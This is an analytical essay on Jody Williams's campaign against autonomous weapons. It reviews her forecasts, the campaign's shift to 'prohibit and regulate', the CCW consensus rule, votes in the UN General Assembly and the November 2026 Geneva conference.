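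Williams thought arms companies and the military drove each other on. She also blamed academics and lawyers for spreading the ideas that nobody can stop a technology and that military research does society "incalculable good". Some military research has benefited everyone, but people can have those benefits without the weapon. Human Rights Watch pointed out that civilian work on lasers continued after the ban on blinding lasers, and that surgeons now use lasers to correct eyesight.

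Williams objected to companies that depended on weapons contracts, and the only company she named in the Democracy Now! interview was an arms maker, Lockheed Martin. She was friendlier towards the technology industry, and often cited the AI researchers who had signed letters against the weapons. The Nobel Women's Initiative counted robotics companies among the campaign's supporters. One was Clearpath Robotics, which promised in August 2014 not to make killer robots (Nextgov, *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?*, 2014).

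Nextgov thought the name "killer robots" was the movement's smartest move, though it noted that nobody had properly defined the term. Critics say the name misleads because it suggests walking machines with wills of their own and makes the weapons seem far off. Williams used the name freely but did not defend it in her 2015 articles, the interview with Mitra or the Georgetown essay.

An American survey described on Duck of Minerva suggests the name did little to create opposition. Most respondents opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and it made little difference whether the question mentioned "lethal robots" or "robotic weapons". Support for a campaign against the weapons didn't depend on the campaign's name either. The survey doesn't settle whether the name misleads, since people may have pictured the Terminator whichever words they read.

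### The 2019 forecast

At a press conference in Berlin on 21 March 2019, Williams and other activists warned that armies could deploy fully autonomous weapons in three to four years (Shalal, 2019, *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'*). Her fellow campaigner Noel Sharkey told a German broadcaster that week that such weapons were already a reality and that he could build one in two weeks, according to DW's *Resistance to killer robots growing* (2019).

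Two years later, a UN panel of experts described the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in the Libyan war in 2020 as weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had chosen and killed a person by itself.

Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that by November 2026 more than 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, and that they pointed to the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, where combatants were already using AI-powered weapons. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's director, said autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", had reached the battlefield. "AI in the targeting cycle" also covers software that only suggests targets to a person.

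Williams was right about the direction, and her timing was much closer than that of the experts of 2012, many of whom expected it to take twenty or thirty years. It is harder to say whether she got the date right. The Libyan drones may have met her description within about a year, but armies rarely reveal whether a person chose a particular target.

A treaty agreed now could not be pre-emptive in the way the laser protocol was. Under the shared definition, it never could have been, since the Phalanx and the Harpy were in service long before the campaign began. Governments could still act before machines that hunt people become common, but Foulkes (2026) reported in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that campaigners feared time was running out for that too.

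If Williams's argument about military need is right, governments will probably be much less willing to sign a ban now. A ban may still be possible, because her earlier campaign won a treaty against antipersonnel mines after armies had relied on them for decades, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### From a ban to "prohibit and regulate"

In December 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) still argued that "only an absolute ban" could deal with all the dangers of fully autonomous weapons. In November 2019, the campaign proposed a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. As Docherty explained, the treaty would cover every weapon that selects and attacks targets using sensors. It would ban those designed to operate without meaningful human control. It would also ban any that target people, even under human control, because identifying people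 by weight, heat or sound treats them as data. Armies could use the others if they kept them under control.

Docherty discussed missile defences and weapons too complex to understand. The other rows of this table apply her rules to weapons that have come up in the debate.

| Weapon | Under the campaign's proposal |
|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot picks each target | Not covered |
| Missile defence such as Iron Dome or Phalanx | Probably allowed, because it fires at munitions in a fairly controlled setting and a person can override it |
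| Munition that hunts for radars, such as the Harpy | Allowed if its users can control it, for example by limiting where and how long it searches |
| Sentry gun that picks out people by itself | Banned, even for defence |
| Weapon too complex for its users to understand | Banned, whatever it targets |

The campaign gave up less than the word "regulate" suggests, because it had never sought to ban Iron Dome or the Phalanx. It also answered Williams's open question about defensive systems by considering what a weapon shoots at and how much control people have over it. The rule on complexity is harder to apply. Docherty's example was weapons that apply force based on machine learning, which most modern target-recognition software uses. Read strictly, the rule would ban many weapons that never fire at people.

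In its 2025 brief, the campaign still asked for both bans, along with rules for all other autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham delivered Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting Discussion* in November 2024. In it, she called the demand to "prohibit and regulate", by then five years old, the campaign's "longstanding call". Adding regulation to its demands brought the campaign closer to Crootof, who had suggested in 2015 that states might regulate what they would not prohibit.

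Williams does not seem to have commented publicly on the change. In the Georgetown essay, written in 2019 or later, she still asked for a treaty "prohibiting weapons that can target and kill human beings on their own", and did not mention regulating any others. That fits the campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people, but leaves unclear what she would want done about a Harpy.

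## Was she right that the UN talks in Geneva could not produce a ban?

So far she has been right. The CCW has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and has not banned any. In November 2026 its members agreed to work on the subject for two more years, without committing to a legally binding result. Williams blamed the consensus rule, under which the CCW adopts a decision only if no member state objects. She also predicted that governments would give up on the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, but they have not done so.

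### The laureates' statement

The members of the CCW agreed to take up autonomous weapons in November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch, though any one of them could have blocked the decision. Wareham (2014) recorded in *Report on Activities* that 86 governments came to the first meeting in May 2014. Five called for a ban (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan), and no government openly said it was developing the weapons.

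Williams delivered a joint statement by winners of the Nobel Peace Prize in her remarks there. Fourteen people and six organisations had signed it by the day the talks opened, according to the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014). The signatories included Archbishop Desmond Tutu and four former presidents: Lech Wałęsa of Poland, F. W. de Klerk of South Africa, Óscar Arias of Costa Rica and José Ramos-Horta of Timor-Leste. The laureates called it "unconscionable" to develop weapons that could select targets and kill people with no human involved. They warned that such weapons would "completely and forever change the face of war" and probably start an arms race. They asked for a public debate on the ethics of the weapons and backed the campaign's goal of a pre-emptive ban.

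The statement was persuasive mainly because of who signed it, since delegates could hardly dismiss four former heads of state as naive about defence. Noel Sharkey and Ronald Arkin debated the technical arguments in front of the delegates. Arkin said a ban would be premature, but he supported a moratorium until governments could agree on definitions. The CCW has never agreed to a ban or a moratorium.

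### Eighteen men

All 18 experts who addressed the meeting were men. In a *Foreign Policy* article that June, Williams wrote that men from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had heard privately that "there were no suitable women to fill the slots". She objected that the UN had urged governments, in Security Council Resolution 1325, to bring more women into decisions about war and peace, and that the organisers had then found no woman fit to give an opinion even on ethics. She did not consider killer robots themselves a women's issue, since they would harm women and men alike. Norway was the only government to protest officially about the lack of women.

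The campaign quickly helped get more women speaking at the talks. Article 36 asked men in the field to promise not to speak on all-male panels, and more than three dozen signed within days. Other members drew up lists of women experts to give to governments. By the 2015 meeting, women made up a third of the 30 speakers. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) lists 12 women among the 34 speakers the following year, or 35%, but elsewhere gives the share as 42%. The campaign had to persuade only the chair on this point, because he invited the speakers, but a treaty required the agreement of every government at the talks.

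### "Dictatorship by one"

In April 2015 Williams still wrote about the CCW as a body that might act. In a newsletter for people at the talks, she said those who wanted human control over weapons were in the ascendancy, and that the CCW did not have to settle for "the lowest common denominator". She may have been less hopeful than she sounded, since she had watched the same convention fail on landmines and was trying to encourage the delegates.

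A year later she was blunter. She told Mitra that in her opening statement to the April 2016 meeting she had called the "obfuscation and confusion" over the weapons deliberate. She said some governments' motto was to go slow and aim low. She also said that consensus "really means dictatorship by one", and that it was appalling that any one country could hold the rest of the world hostage. The invitation in Stop Killer Robots' *Transparency is Not Enough* (2016) listed her as the featured speaker at "Moving Forward with Momentum", an event on the last day about where the process should go next.

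Wareham's account of that last day shows how the rule works in practice. The chair had been revising a short set of recommendations since the middle of the week, and governments accepted his fourth draft. China was not satisfied with it but accepted it. India asked for an extra phrase and got it. Russia called more formal talks premature and said that the text would not prejudge what came next. Under the final text, the CCW's review conference in December "may decide to establish" a group of governmental experts, which would look for "possible recommendations on options".

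Even so, the campaign had wanted such a group, and Williams told Mitra that she was "guardedly optimistic" about getting one. The December conference set it up, but the group's meetings did not produce a treaty either. By the time she wrote her essay for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Williams had lost patience. She wrote that consensus "will never" lead to dealing meaningfully with the weapons, and that supporters of a ban already believed the CCW had "run its course".

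The CCW banned blinding lasers by consensus, so "never" is too strong if the claim is about the consensus rule itself. The rule prevents a ban only when at least one member is determined to keep the weapon, and several members are determined to keep lethal autonomous weapons.

### Treaties made elsewhere

Williams's alternative, negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, came from her own work on landmines. The landmine campaign first asked the CCW to turn its existing protocol on mines into a ban. In 1996 the members adopted an amended protocol that fell far short of a ban, and Canada invited governments that wanted one to negotiate separately. They agreed on a treaty in September 1997, five years after the campaign began. Much the same happened with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The CCW failed to deal with them in 2006, Norway started talks elsewhere, and governments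 adopted a convention against them in 2008.

Williams told Mitra that a treaty is only a contract, and that if she had a big enough house she could invite the countries of the world to negotiate one in her living room. She said that opponents of the landmine ban were "absolutely horrified" when the talks moved, because they lost control. In May 2013, the United States, Britain and Pakistan were among the countries that asked for autonomous weapons to go to the CCW, where each would have a veto. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, so the request does not by itself show that the United States and Britain wanted to control the talks in order to prevent one.

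Citizens' groups play a large part in her model. Williams, Goose and Wareham called such groups' work with governments "citizen diplomacy" in the subtitle of *Banning Landmines*, a book they edited in 2008. At the 2016 meeting, five members of the campaign spoke as invited experts, and Wareham went to the off-the-record consultations to ask for clear language on human control. Williams told Mitra that without the campaign the talks "would never have happened", and that even if they failed, "countries are being organized".

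The campaign clearly sped things up, but it was not the only influence. Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, presented his own report on lethal robots to the Human Rights Council a month after the campaign's launch. Citizens' groups need a government to call a conference to negotiate a ban, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. By November 2026, no government had done this for autonomous weapons.

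The Georgetown essay predicted that the treaty would "end up being negotiated outside of the UN". But governments can move the negotiations out of the CCW and still keep them within the UN. The CCW is a treaty with 128 members, who meet on UN premises in Geneva. The General Assembly in New York includes all 193 UN members and decides by vote. In December 2016 it called a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers stayed away but could not stop the treaty, which the conference adopted in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1.

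| Forum | Who takes part | How they decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Its members | Consensus | Ban on blinding lasers (1995) |
| Conference called by the General Assembly | Any UN member | By vote if they disagree | Ban on nuclear weapons (2017) |
| Conference called by willing governments | Those that accept the invitation | By rules they choose | Bans on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) |

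### The votes in New York

Large majorities in the General Assembly have supported resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, so it might seem the obvious place for a treaty. Each resolution goes to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The 2023 resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns about the weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The 2024 resolution arranged talks in New York open to every country, according to the campaign's *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

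| Year | Votes in favour, First Committee | Votes in favour, full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156 | 164 |

The full Assembly's totals come from the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026 another resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support was very high from the start and has hardly changed.

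These votes were for more talks, not a ban, and a government gives up little by supporting talks. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as voting against that year's resolution in the full Assembly, and China, India and Israel among the 15 countries that abstained.

The majority in the General Assembly could have avoided the veto by calling a treaty conference, as it did for nuclear weapons. Instead, the 2025 resolution asked the CCW, where the veto applies, to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

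### The November 2026 conference

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the last good opportunity to start them. Deen reported that Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

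There were some grounds for hope. In September nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They had at last resolved by consensus the argument over definitions, which Williams called a ploy. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

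Only five governments had called for a ban at the 2014 meeting, and the campaign's list had reached 14 by April 2016. A binding instrument is a looser demand than a ban, but support had clearly grown a great deal. That growth was not enough under the consensus rule, because a single objector could block a proposal with 98 supporters.

The talks ran through Friday night, and early on Saturday 21 November the members agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He did not name the countries in that account. Campaigners blamed the United States and especially Russia, according to ABC News' *Nations at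 UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The members could produce a treaty by 2028, or a declaration that no government has to obey. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" and wanted work to begin the following Monday, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Beatrice Fihn, who had led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

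Nakamitsu has a point, because the CCW had never before promised to draft an instrument on these weapons. Thöni expects the work to separate the weapons that the laws of war forbid from those that governments should regulate. A modest text that the United States and Russia accept is therefore possible, and Williams's "never" could still prove wrong. A ban on weapons the two countries want is much less likely, since both keep their veto over the outcome.

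Her other prediction has been less accurate. She expected governments to pursue the treaty elsewhere unless the CCW changed course dramatically, but years later the seven governments pressing hardest for negotiations were still making their proposal in Geneva.

### A treaty without the great powers

Those governments have a good reason to stay in the talks. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United States, Russia and Israel could ignore one that others wrote without them. Campaigners reply that a treaty stigmatizes a weapon, which changes how even countries that don't join behave. The record of the Mine Ban Treaty partly supports each side.

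For a long time the campaigners seemed to be right. More than 160 countries joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and they destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, but it stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and has barely used them since the Gulf War of 1991. That restraint began before the treaty existed, so public pressure may have contributed more to it than the treaty did.

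Then Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines across large parts of the country. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty banning them. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia and thought they might soon need mines, gave notice that they were leaving. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, since the treaty does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. About 160 countries remain in the treaty.

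The same countries are likely to resist a treaty on autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all abstained on the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch. If willing governments wrote their own treaty, it might well start without these countries or the great powers.

Stigma also depends on people finding out who has used the weapon, and an autonomous drone is hard to tell from a piloted one. Investors may be easier to shame than armies. Wareham reported that the ethics council of Norway's $830 billion state pension fund said in March 2016 that it would start monitoring companies that might develop fully autonomous weapons, even though no treaty banned them.

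The CCW's record on landmines is also better than Williams allowed. She told Mitra that the review in the 1990s had weakened the convention, but the amended protocol extended the rules on mines to civil wars and banned antipersonnel mines that detectors cannot find. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted these rules, which were weak. None of them has joined the Mine Ban Treaty, the full ban that most other countries negotiated elsewhere and joined. Governments could try both routes again, drafting a text in Geneva that the great powers might accept while willing governments start work on a stricter treaty.
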